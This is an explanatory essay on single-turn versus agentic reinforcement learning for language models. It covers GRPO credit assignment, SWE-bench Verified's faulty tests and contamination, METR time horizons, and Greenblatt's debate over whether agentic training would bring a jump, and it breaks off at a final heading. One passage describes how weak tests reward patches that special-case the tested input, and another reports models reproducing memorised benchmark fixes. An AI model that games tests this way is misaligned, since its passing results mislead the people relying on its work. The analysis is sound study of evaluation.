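# Single-turn and agentic reinforcement learning for language models: which has been scaled, and what it means for software engineering

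## How training on one answer differs from training on a whole task

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply RL after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. That text includes a lot of code and mathematics, both good and bad, and RL is one way to make the model more likely to produce correct answers and code that runs.

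When a task has a checkable result, the score can come from an automatic check called a verifier. For a maths problem, the verifier compares the model's final answer with the known one. For software, it usually runs unit tests, which are short programs that call the code and check that it returns the expected result.

Developers train models against verifiers in two settings. In single-turn training, the model writes one response, including its reasoning, and receives no outside input before the verifier scores it. In agentic training, the model acts, sees the result, and acts again, often for dozens of turns, before the verifier scores its work. In 2025, observers disagreed about whether developers had scaled up only single-turn training, and about what would happen to software engineering once they scaled up agentic training too.

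### One bug, two exercises

Suppose an invoicing program has a bug. A customer whose monthly subscription starts on 31 January gets the next invoice on 3 March, and none in February. The bug is in dates.py, where a function adds 31 days to the last invoice date instead of moving to the next calendar month.

In the single-turn exercise, the prompt contains the bug report and the full text of dates.py. The model may reason for thousands of words before it writes a patch, which is a set of changed lines, but it cannot run anything. The training software applies the patch, runs the tests, and records 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. One complete attempt, from prompt to score, is called a rollout. If the patch contains a typo that any Python interpreter would have caught immediately, the only feedback the model gets is the score of 0.

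The agentic exercise starts with only the bug report. The model has a copy of the repository (the project's files) and can run commands in it. On turn 1 it lists the files. On turn 4 it searches for "invoice date" and gets 23 matches, most of them irrelevant. By turn 9 it has found dates.py, and on turn 12 it writes a short script that reproduces the fault. On turn 15 it edits the function. On turn 16 it runs the project's existing tests, and two fail because reminders.py, which emails customers before each invoice, has its own copy of the date calculation and the two copies no longer match. The model spends the next twenty-odd turns reading reminders.py, editing it, breaking something else and repairing that. After it submits on turn 40, the verifier runs for the first time, using tests the model has never seen, and returns a single 1 or 0.

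A language model produces only text, so a program called the harness gives it tools, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical harness, which provides shell commands, an edit command that replaces a range of lines, search and navigation utilities, and a submit command that ends the attempt. Most harnesses also set an interaction budget, the maximum number of turns an agent may take.

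An environment consists of the task, the software it runs in and the verifier. Wolfe explains in *Agentic RL* that each rollout needs its own copy of the environment, because an agent changes files as it works and those edits would otherwise interfere with other attempts. Single-turn training on maths needs only a list of questions and a list of answers.

### Two kinds of decision problem

Golubev and colleagues formally treat the one-answer task as a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player pulls the lever once, collects any payout, and the game ends. Similarly, the model gets the prompt, takes one action (the whole answer), and receives the reward.

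A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one, so even a maths answer is a long series of choices. Answering a single question can still be treated as a degenerate case of sequential decision-making, because the environment contributes nothing between choices. Each new situation is just the old text plus the token the model has picked.

They model repository repair as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of repeated choice: each action changes the state of the world, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent observes only part of the state. The invoicing bug fits this model as follows.

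| Element | One patch from one prompt | Repair inside the repository |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | Every file, all source code, every running process; mostly hidden from the model |
| Action | The complete answer | One command, with any reasoning that precedes it |
| Observation | The prompt, once | The bug report first, then whatever each command prints |
| Basis for the next choice | There is no next choice | The history of all actions and observations so far |
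| Reward | 1 or 0 for the answer | 0 at every step until the end, then 1 or 0 for the final patch |

On turn *t*, the agent's history is *h*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ), where each *o* is an observation and each *a* is an action. The model assigns a probability to every possible next action given that history. The goal of training is to raise the average final reward.

The main practical difference is that in the agentic exercise the model has to find hidden information itself and know when to stop looking. The faulty code in reminders.py is part of the state from the start, but it enters the history only when the model runs the tests on turn 16. In the single-turn exercise, whoever wrote the prompt decided what the model needed to know and left reminders.py out.

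*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a broader survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), makes the same distinction between one step and many. It also allows partial rewards for progress on a sub-task, whereas Golubev and colleagues reward the model only at the end, for a successful fix.

### How a score changes the model

A score of 1 is hard to interpret by itself, because the model may have done something clever or the task may have been so easy that any attempt would have passed. RL methods therefore compare each score with a baseline and learn from the difference, called the advantage.

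An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict how well an attempt will turn out. The critic is typically about as large as the model in training, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped it. Its replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's own average as the baseline. For attempt *i* in a group of *G* attempts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage is

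*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

Say the model makes eight attempts at the invoicing bug and two pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distances from that mean are 0.5625 for each success and 0.0625 for each failure. They add up to 1.5, and 1.5 divided by 8 is 0.1875, whose square root is 0.433. A success therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and a failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. (Dividing by the number of attempts follows the formula in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026). Software that divides by one fewer gets 0.463, and slightly smaller advantages.)

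The training software then raises the probability of each token in the two successful answers, given the text before it, and lowers it for each token in the six failed answers, in proportion to those numbers. A rule called clipping limits how much one update can change these probabilities.

The division produces larger advantages in groups where nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the method's biases. When one attempt in eight succeeds, the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. When seven succeed, the one failure gets −2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and Golubev and colleagues discard such groups.

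Under this scheme, the model learns nothing from a bug it fails to fix in all eight attempts, however close the best one came. This matters a good deal for long tasks, because the model must sometimes solve the tasks it trains on, and a model new to working in a repository may solve very few. Golubev and colleagues dealt with this by fine-tuning their model on its own successful attempts before starting RL, mainly so that it would format its commands properly.

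### The trouble with crediting a step

If the same eight attempts are 40-turn rollouts, again with two successes, each successful rollout still gets +1.73 and each failed one −0.58. The training software applies the rollout's number to every token the model wrote from turn 1 to turn 40. The rollout also contains text the model did not write, such as file listings and test logs. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, mask such text so that it has no effect on the update.

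Suppose all eight rollouts opened dates.py. That step received +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times, which sums to zero if we ignore differences in wording and length. This is the right result, because a step common to every attempt cannot explain why some failed. Now suppose only the two successful rollouts ran the full test suite after the first edit, and so discovered reminders.py. Running the tests received +1.73 twice and no negative values, so it becomes more likely.

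But suppose the same two successful rollouts also read the project's licence file twice, for no reason. Reading the licence gets exactly the same credit as the step that solved the problem. And if five of the six failures began with a script to reproduce the fault, while the two successes skipped it, training discourages a habit that most programmers would recommend. The rewards, two 1s and six 0s, contain no information that could separate the step that solved the problem from steps that just happened to be in the same rollout.

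This is the credit assignment problem. The agent does still learn, because over many tasks the accidents tend to cancel out. Running the tests keeps appearing in successful rollouts, while reading the licence does not. But this averaging requires more rollouts, and a 40-turn rollout has more room for accidents than a single patch and takes more compute to produce. Golubev and colleagues improved their agent substantially this way, but they still list credit assignment as a fundamental challenge and say that spreading one estimate over thousands of tokens can make updates noisy and inefficient.

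Single-turn training has the problem too. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on a 2025 maths competition, and GRPO gives all of those tokens one number as well. The survey states that there is no universal multiplier for how much worse many turns make the problem, because the noise depends on how the actions relate to each other and on the baseline. That statement should take precedence over the survey's earlier estimate that a 100-turn task reduces the signal per action roughly a hundredfold.

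The survey's case is stronger for differences of kind, such as replay. To find out whether line 12 of a maths solution was the mistake, a researcher can have the model finish the solution several times from the end of line 11 and several times from the end of line 12, then compare how many of each come out right. To test turn 17 of a repository rollout this way, the researcher must also restore every file and running process to its condition at turn 17, which may be impossible if the agent has since called an outside service.

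Judging a step on its own is also harder. A line of algebra is right or wrong when the model writes it, but a search's value depends on what it returns. Zhang separates three things that look identical in a failed rollout: a poor decision, a reasonable decision based on poor information, and a deliberate attempt to find something out. Most methods in the survey do not make this distinction. The search on turn 4 that returned 23 mostly useless matches may have been the best move available.

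Excluding some rollouts from training can backfire. Some teams discard any rollout that exceeds the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) because they think such attempts only add noise. Golubev and colleagues found that in their setting, overlong rollouts often came from the agent getting stuck in a loop. Discarding them removes the penalty for looping, which can make loops more common.

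They suggest three fixes: intermediate rewards, such as for passing some of the tests; a critic that estimates the advantage at each step; and several rollouts that share an opening and then diverge, which makes the effect of later decisions easier to see. Developers have adopted at least one of these. Wolfe quotes the developers of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, who moved from GRPO back to PPO and its critic for long tasks. Their harness summarised very long rollouts and split them into pieces. Because different attempts at the same task yielded different numbers of pieces, comparison within a group stopped working well. The critic, a compute-intensive component that GRPO removed for maths, has therefore returned for some agents.

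### Interactive is one question, software is another

A task can be interactive or not, and about software or not, and all four combinations exist. Discussions of RL for coding often conflate these two distinctions.

| | Not about software | About software |
|---|---|---|
| **One answer** | Competition maths | Single-patch repair |
| **Many turns** | Web search | Repository repair |

Competition maths is the standard single-turn case. *DeepSeekMath* trained on about 144,000 questions related to two collections, one of school word problems and one of competition problems. It used 64 attempts per question, capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, and scored the answers with a trained reward model, though later work often checks them directly. By comparison, Golubev and colleagues made 10 attempts per task and eventually allowed each up to 131,000 tokens, including the transcript.

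The first version of the invoicing bug is an example of single-patch repair. Golubev and colleagues put SWE-RL, which Wei and colleagues published in 2025, in this category. SWE-RL trained a model on real software problems, but the model generated the complete patch in one pass, so the method avoided the difficulties of a long interaction.

Web search is an interactive task that involves no programming. An agent sends a query, reads the results, narrows the query and eventually answers. Zhang describes one method for such agents, CriticSearch, in which a second model, given the right answer, reviews the finished search and scores each query. The problem of assigning credit to individual steps is the same as for an agent working in a repository.

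A company that reports "RL on coding tasks" has not said whether it trained the model on single answers or on whole tasks. It may have used thousands of programming puzzles, each with one answer. An agent trained on web search, meanwhile, may have learned to keep track of a long task and recover from dead ends, but whether those habits carry over to code has to be measured.

Some methods fall between the rows. Wang and Ammanabrolu complain that some research labelled "multi-turn" takes a single question and inserts tool calls. Wolfe describes an example, ToRL, which lets a model run code while it solves maths problems. Most of its experiments allowed one call per problem. This technically meets the definition of agentic training, because the model sees the tool's output before its answer is scored. But one call to a calculator-like tool uses almost none of the skills that the 40-turn repair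 requires, so it is weak evidence that anyone has scaled agentic training.

### The two yardsticks

Most claims about progress in software engineering rest on one of two measures, and each has faults that limit what it can settle.

SWE-bench Verified, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The system under test gets the text of a GitHub issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch. Two groups of tests, both hidden from the system, are then run on the patched code. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group already passed on the old code and is run again to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The score is the percentage of issues for which every test passes.

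The problems are mostly small. Annotators estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced developer under 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. So even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model can do work that lasts a day.

A score also doesn't show that a model can work interactively. When OpenAI launched the set, the best open-source result for its model GPT-4o, 33.2%, came from a harness called Agentless, on which SWE-RL later built its one-pass training. Which row of the grid the benchmark tests therefore depends on the harness. The harness can also affect the score more than the model does. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on a related, easier set ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the program around it. SWE-bench's own site offers a separate "Bash Only" leaderboard for comparing models, because its full leaderboard mixes simple agent loops with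 systems that make many attempts and review them.

OpenAI had built SWE-bench Verified to get rid of bad tests. Software developers screened 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, and the process removed 68.3% of them. Some bad tests remained, however, and in February 2026 OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It also urged other developers to stop.

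Its reasons were of two kinds, and the first concerned the tests. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix need not have. For example, one set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that nobody had asked for. The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

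The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 had trouble with, which were the only ones the audit covered. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. That is enough to make comparisons between the top scores unreliable, since the best published score had moved from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months.

The second reason was contamination. The problems and their solutions are public, and models train on public code. To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or word-for-word details for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible to solve without inside knowledge. In its reasoning on one of them, it identified from memory the release of the Django web framework that introduced a parameter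 the tests required but the description didn't mention.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real ability. That seems fair for the newest models at the top of the table, but it goes further than the evidence for lower scores, because the audit did not estimate how much memorisation raises a score. Comparing one model before and after RL, in the same harness, is more reliable than comparing models from different companies, because whatever the model memorised in pretraining was there before RL began. RL might still make that memory easier to use, though. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where it posts its own results. Epoch runs 484 of the 500 problems. It also upgraded its harness significantly in February 2026, so comparisons between its scores from before and after that month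 need care.

The other measure is the time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs a model on the same tasks. It fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may take more or less time, and it can still fail at shorter tasks.

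The time horizon is a closer measure than SWE-bench Verified of what agentic training is meant to improve, because its longer tasks require a model to use tools over many turns. But a 50% success rate is a low standard for work that someone has to rely on, and the horizon at 80% success is much shorter. The tasks have clear instructions and a definite scoring method, which much real software work lacks. The human times depend on who does the task, since a newcomer to a codebase needs longer than its maintainer. The estimate also needs tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. Once a model solves nearly every task in the set, so few failures remain that a handful of tasks can change the estimate a lot.

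## The view that agentic training had been neglected and would bring a jump

After OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, some observers began to wonder what would happen if developers applied the same kind of training to software engineering. In *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025 and 2026?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out the case for expecting a jump. He had found it fairly compelling around the time of the o3 announcement, but by July 2025, when he wrote the post, he only partly believed it, mainly because that year's models had improved less than the argument implied.

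He gave his reasons as a short list of possibilities. As premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. Developers were using little compute for RL compared with what they could afford, so they could increase it quickly.
2. OpenAI had put its RL effort mostly into single-turn tasks and had not tried hard at agentic software engineering.
3. Programs can check a great deal of software work automatically, so the method that brought large gains in maths should work there too.
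4. More agentic training on software brings large gains, and those gains do not run out soon.
5. These gains would come on top of the existing trend, because agentic training had not been driving it.

Therefore, once developers scale up RL on agentic software engineering, models will get better at it much faster than the trend predicts.

Greenblatt made the claims about compute and neglect, each with a "maybe". The point about checking comes from his August follow-up post, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), where he recalled expecting very fast progress especially on programming tasks that are easy to verify. He did not state the last two premises, but the conclusion needs both. For instance, if agentic training had already been producing the trend, more of it might only keep the trend going.

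| Claim | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| RL compute had room to grow | Which kind of training the developers have scaled |
| Developers had neglected agentic software work | Which kind of training the developers have scaled; Why single-turn training came first; Whether skills from single-turn training carry over to software agents |
| Software is easy to check | Why single-turn training came first; Which abilities agentic training strengthens and which it leaves behind |
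| More agentic training brings large gains | How much agentic training raises scores on software tasks; The view that reinforcement learning gives falling returns on longer tasks |
| The gains would come on top of the trend | The view that agentic training was already part of the trend |
| Conclusion: a jump | Whether software-engineering ability jumped in 2025 and 2026 |

### Why the argument was plausible

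Greenblatt had put rough numbers on the compute claim in May 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* OpenAI had reported using ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. He guessed that o3's RL run used about as much compute as pretraining GPT-4, and that companies already had the hardware for a run around 30 times larger. He also expected the compute used in the largest training runs to grow about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase takes about 2.7 years. A company that made the increase in one year by moving existing hardware to RL would get nearly three years of normal growth in that year.

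If his guess about o3 was right, RL compute was no longer small compared with the pretraining of older models, only compared with the hardware that companies had by 2025. The room for a thirtyfold increase was also limited, since it amounts to about one and a half tenfold steps like the one from o1 to o3. On this argument, progress should come in a burst and then slow once RL has used up the spare hardware. Greenblatt guessed that gains on agentic software tasks would stay fairly steady for each tenfold increase in compute, over at least the next two or three such increases. That would cover the burst, but he treated diminishing returns as an open question.

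The claim that OpenAI had neglected agentic work was conjecture, though the pattern of progress gave it some support. Redwood Research's May post notes very large recent improvements in maths and competition programming that did not seem to carry over as well to other fields. If training mostly improves the skills it targets, progress on repository work might have been slower just because developers had not yet trained models for it.

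The case for a jump from agentic training in particular is strongest if skills learned in other kinds of training transfer weakly to agentic work. In the compute argument, Greenblatt allowed that developers could get better software agents either by training directly on useful work or by training on something more arbitrary, such as competition programming, and relying on transfer. If transfer is strong, developers can improve agents without building any repository environments, but their single-turn training would already have delivered part of the gain, so neglecting agentic training would have held agents back less.

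Software's clearest advantage over most other kinds of work is that it is easier to check. Many software projects come with tests that their developers wrote for their own use. By contrast, the trade newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that people call defining a reward for less narrow tasks a "dark art".

Greenblatt later decided that he had underrated this advantage. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he wrote that when tasks are easy to check, developers can train against the checks, and a model at work can write its own tests and correct its program until they pass. He had expected the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas to be about four times the horizon on METR's tasks, but he now put it at around 20 times.

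That strengthens the premise about checking but makes the argument harder to test. An agent can do better without further training by spending longer testing its own work, so strong results on easily checked software don't by themselves show what agentic training contributed.

### What would have counted as a jump

Before OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt's median forecast for its time horizon was 2.75 hours, slightly below the 3 hours implied by the trend. Time horizons had been doubling about every four months in 2024 and 2025, o3's was 1.5 hours, and he expected GPT-5 to arrive four months after o3.

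He would have counted a horizon above 6 hours, two doublings from o3, as a jump, which he thought was plausible but unlikely. He originally wrote 8 hours because he mistakenly thought o3's horizon was 2 hours. He also wanted comparable results on several measures, because he worried that METR's tasks were becoming less informative for longer horizons.

Six hours is one doubling above the trend, or about four months early. That is a reasonable test for a single release, but it can confirm a jump more easily than it can show that progress has fallen behind, because, as Greenblatt pointed out, 2 hours and 3 hours are hard to tell apart.

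His August post gave a higher figure for 2025 as a whole, saying that very fast progress might have meant an 8-hour horizon by then. It would also have meant a nearly perfect score on SWE-bench Verified without extra compute at run time, and perhaps 75–80% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes when METR tested it, below both thresholds.

The 8-hour figure assumed that companies would both greatly scale up RL and get their largest training runs to work well. In July, Greenblatt had listed better pretraining as a separate reason to expect fast progress, since earlier large runs might have gone wrong for fairly random reasons. Missing the 8-hour mark is therefore evidence against the two assumptions together, but it doesn't show which one was wrong. A 6-hour result wouldn't have established that RL scaling was responsible either, because GPT-5 could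 have reached it through better pretraining.

### Good environments as the missing ingredient

By September 2025, in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt was arguing with unnamed people who accepted that companies had scaled up RL but said they had done it badly. These people argued that companies could not find enough decent environments quickly, so they spent their compute on "very crappy" ones. They expected performance to rise a lot once companies had good environments, which might be soon. Greenblatt doubted this because he thought better environments were already helping to drive the trend.

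The objection is serious because a bad environment can waste nearly any amount of compute. If the hidden tests for the invoicing bug check only the February invoice, a patch that handles February as a special case will pass, and training will make such patches more likely. If the tests require details missing from the bug report, as some in SWE-bench Verified do, correct patches will fail and training will discourage them. If the bug is so easy that all eight attempts pass, the model learns nothing from them. A company that ran millions of such rollouts could truthfully report a huge increase in RL compute, though much of it would be wasted.

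xAI, the developer of the Grok models, may be an example. It seemed to have scaled up RL a great deal without a matching leap in ability, and in July Greenblatt thought it possible that most of this was inefficient training on poor environments. He also thought xAI might simply have been behind in its methods, so its case doesn't settle much.

Staff at Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, had made a more ambitious version of the argument in June 2025. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare RL with language models before GPT-3, when developers got the best results by fine-tuning a pretrained model for each task. GPT-3 could do many different tasks after seeing a few examples, often better than the specialised models. They argue that RL is still at the earlier stage, and that training in narrow environments produces skills that break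 down outside them. They expect training across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to unfamiliar tasks.

Barnett and colleagues estimate how much work this requires by starting from DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, those would take a person about six years of continuous work. The RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and they estimate that an RL run comparable to a frontier model's pretraining would use about a thousand times as many. Scaling the tasks in proportion gives roughly 6,000 years of human work. They take 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude and compare it to the total effort that went into Windows Server 2008. They acknowledge that future runs may reuse tasks more or less than DeepSeek did, which would change the figure.

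Their thousandfold gap is much larger than Greenblatt's thirtyfold one mainly because he started from o3 rather than DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 is also a poor guide to how much agentic training other developers had done by mid-2025, because the figures are for training on maths problems.

To fill the gap, the essay proposes "replication training", in which the model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new one that behaves identically. Targets could range from a simple command-line tool that encrypts files to websites, professional software and games. There is plenty of software to copy, and the new program's output can be checked against the original's. On the bigger projects, the model would have to follow instructions exactly, notice its own earlier mistakes and keep going through work that might take a person months. The essay acknowledges that thorough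 tests are hard to write and that programmers rarely need an exact copy of something. It also says that this training probably would not teach high-level management, or planning outside narrow areas of software.

Two months later, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, the same three writers (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) expected AI companies to move within about a year from large numbers of cheap tasks to fewer, better ones costing a few thousand dollars each. Specialists would spend months acquiring the background knowledge to build them. The writers favor varied tasks in both essays, but developers could turn existing software into replication tasks fairly quickly, whereas a collection that specialists build by hand would grow much more slowly. Slow growth in the supply of good environments could bring a lot of progress without a jump.

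Mechanize also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it would profit if companies decided they needed better environments. That is a reason to check its estimates, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Models might eventually build good environments themselves, which would remove much of the human labour. Greenblatt accepted that this could accelerate progress, but he expected the help to arrive gradually. He also accepted that the argument about environments could be right if companies had missed most of the value of decent environments and if improving them was a much better use of resources than any alternative. Both conditions depend on facts internal to the companies, and in September 2025 he saw little public evidence for either.

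### How long to wait

GPT-5's result is less conclusive than it seems if scaling up agentic training just takes time. A commenter on Greenblatt's July post made this point by comparing agentic training to chatbots. In 2020, someone might have predicted that companies would fine-tune language models into chatbots and sell them to a mass market. By mid-2022 this had not happened, and some well-informed people wondered whether the models had reached their limits. Within a year, developers had solved the problems and chatbots had a mass market.

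The same person mostly agreed with Greenblatt, and no longer thought that redirecting existing effort to agentic software training would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence. The comparison shows that a good idea can look like a failure for two years, but so can plenty of bad ones, so we can't use it to judge whether this idea is good.

Vladimir Nesov gave a more specific estimate in a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of Greenblatt's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, based on how long other companies took to match OpenAI's chatbots before RL with verifiers became important. Anthropic took about a year and a half, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google had not caught up after more than two years, and its first chatbot at that level, Gemini 2.5 Pro, already relied on RL with verifiers. He treated xAI's Grok 4 as a similar case. Nesov concluded that developers would take about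 two years to learn to do RL with verifiers well, reaching that point in 2026 or 2027.

He based his estimate on only three companies, all of which were trying to catch up with a competitor that had already shown what was possible. The estimate also covers RL with verifiers in general, so it could be right even if agentic software training brought no special jump. But it does give an approximate date by which the wait should end, and as of October 2026 that date has not passed.

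## The view that agentic training was already part of the trend

Greenblatt's doubts about a jump began with the models released in the first half of 2025. In *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025*, he wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had performed somewhat worse than the neglect argument implied. If a lot of RL on agentic software tasks could bring a massive improvement, either Anthropic hadn't worked out how to do it, or it was already scaling up that training and its releases included the gains.

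One company's releases aren't enough to settle the question, and Greenblatt thought Anthropic might be substantially worse at RL than OpenAI. Reasoning before acting seemed to help OpenAI's models with agentic software work but not Anthropic's. Users of Claude Code disputed this in the comments, and one reply made the weaker claim that reasoning helps OpenAI's models a lot but Anthropic's not much.

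His point about o3 bears more directly on the premise that agentic training has been neglected. He had assumed that OpenAI trained o3 mostly on other things, so that a later focus on software would bring new gains. By July he believed that o3's training, at least for the released version, had focused on software more than he had thought, and that the returns "weren't that big". If so, o3's results already included part of the gain that people were waiting for. But his evidence was indirect: rumours, signs that OpenAI was training on software tasks, and products such as its coding agent Codex. "Software tasks" could also mean single patches, in which case training on whole repositories may still have been neglected.

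OpenAI had also released nothing substantially better than o3 at software engineering in the seven months since announcing it, though o3 had been available for only three of those months. xAI's large scale-up had not produced a large improvement either, but Greenblatt gave that little weight because xAI might have done it badly.

GPT-5 did not change the trend much. In his August post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. Progress in 2025 was therefore roughly 50% faster than the historical rate, but it included no very large jump, despite big increases in RL and several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. A reader suggested that OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than impressive. Greenblatt replied in the comments that he had changed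 his mind mostly because of the rest of the year, and that the release had just prompted him to write it up.

### How large advances add up to a steady trend

In May, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that METR's time horizon looked surprisingly smooth even though the main source of gains was probably shifting. By September he had turned this observation into a general argument. The existing trend, he wrote in his Redwood Research post on environments, has future improvements "priced in", just as a share price already reflects news that investors expect.

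If the time horizon doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year, and an advance worth three months of progress multiplies it by about 1.41. Researchers who saw a 41% gain from one idea could reasonably think they had found something big, but the field needs four such advances every year just to stay on the trend.

Greenblatt put better RL environments in this category. He expected that they had already produced a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, and that they would keep doing so for another year or two. On this view, companies would need to keep improving their environments to stay on the trend. A promising idea is therefore no reason to expect faster progress, because there has nearly always been one, but a lack of promising ideas would be a reason to expect a slowdown. He thought the supply of ideas could keep up because the effort going into AI had been growing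 exponentially.

An experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and some people expected the advance in verification behind it to bring much faster progress generally. Greenblatt guessed that the advance was worth less than a quarter of a year of progress in agentic software engineering. Google DeepMind did about as well, probably without the same advance. If two companies can reach the same result by different methods, losing one of those methods would have slowed the field less than it might seem.

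There is also some evidence that progress would have slowed without new advances. A commenter on the July post pointed out that the time horizon rose only from 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 9 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, less than one doubling in 14 months. Progress sped up after reasoning models arrived. This fits the idea that a new source of gains takes over as an old one fades. The change in pace also means the trend line was not especially straight.

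Greenblatt accepted that some breakthroughs do break the trend. He counted perhaps two in about twenty years: deep learning at substantial scale, starting with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and large-scale generative pretraining, starting with GPT-1. That is about one per decade, though he was open to a rate between one every seven years and one every twenty. If such breakthroughs arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in any two-year period is about 18%, or between 10% and 25% across his range. Two examples are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but the calculation illustrates why Greenblatt thought a massive break was possible but unlikely.

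### Objections and replies

Companies may have started working on environment quality late, in which case better environments can't explain much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, and most of the gain is still to come. Greenblatt replied that effort spent on environments has to be taken from other work. Suppose a company moves a team from work that would have improved its model by 10 points to work on environments that improves it by 12. The environments add 12 points, but the company is only 2 points ahead of where it would have been. Companies have always shifted effort like this, so the trend already includes the benefits.

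The reply holds only if companies' earlier choices were reasonably good. If the old project was worth 2 points, moving to the new one gains 10. Companies have few people who can test such ideas, and large experiments are expensive, so they could plausibly overlook a much better option for a year. Greenblatt allowed for this but thought it too specific to assume without evidence.

He was also sceptical that progress would speed up sharply once models could build good environments themselves. Long before models can do this alone, they can help people build mediocre ones, so the gain would come gradually. He guessed that engineers take a few days to build a new class of high-quality environments. A model would therefore need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% reliability, which he expected in about three years.

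Checking the results may be harder than producing them. A model can write tests for the invoicing bug in seconds, but someone still has to notice if they cover only the February invoice. Greenblatt raised his estimates of what models could do in 2026, but still wrote for Redwood Research that year that it is not very easy to verify whether an environment is reasonable.

Another objection is that companies have been botching their largest training runs and will improve quickly once they stop. Greenblatt agreed that companies botch these runs, but he expected some waste in every generation of models because a company gets only one or a few attempts at its maximum scale, often on a new cluster of machines. By the time it has learned to train well at that scale, it is already moving to a larger one.

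He also put a limit on how much companies could gain by fixing the problem. If a botched run wasted more than three-quarters of its compute, the company could do better by training at a quarter of the scale until it had solved the problems. So fixing the run should be worth at most a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines hardware with better algorithms. In May, Greenblatt had estimated that effective compute grows about 16-fold a year, as hardware use grows 3.5-fold and algorithms become 4.5 times as efficient. Since 4 × 4 = 16, a fourfold gain equals about half a year of growth at that rate.

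Greenblatt didn't consider that a huge effect, but it could be enough to count as a jump by the standard he set in July. He had said then that a 6-hour time horizon for GPT-5 would count, though it was only about four months ahead of the trend. A company that recovered the full fourfold loss in a single release would exceed that. His reply is a stronger argument against a lasting acceleration than against one unusually good model.

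### RL catching up with pretraining

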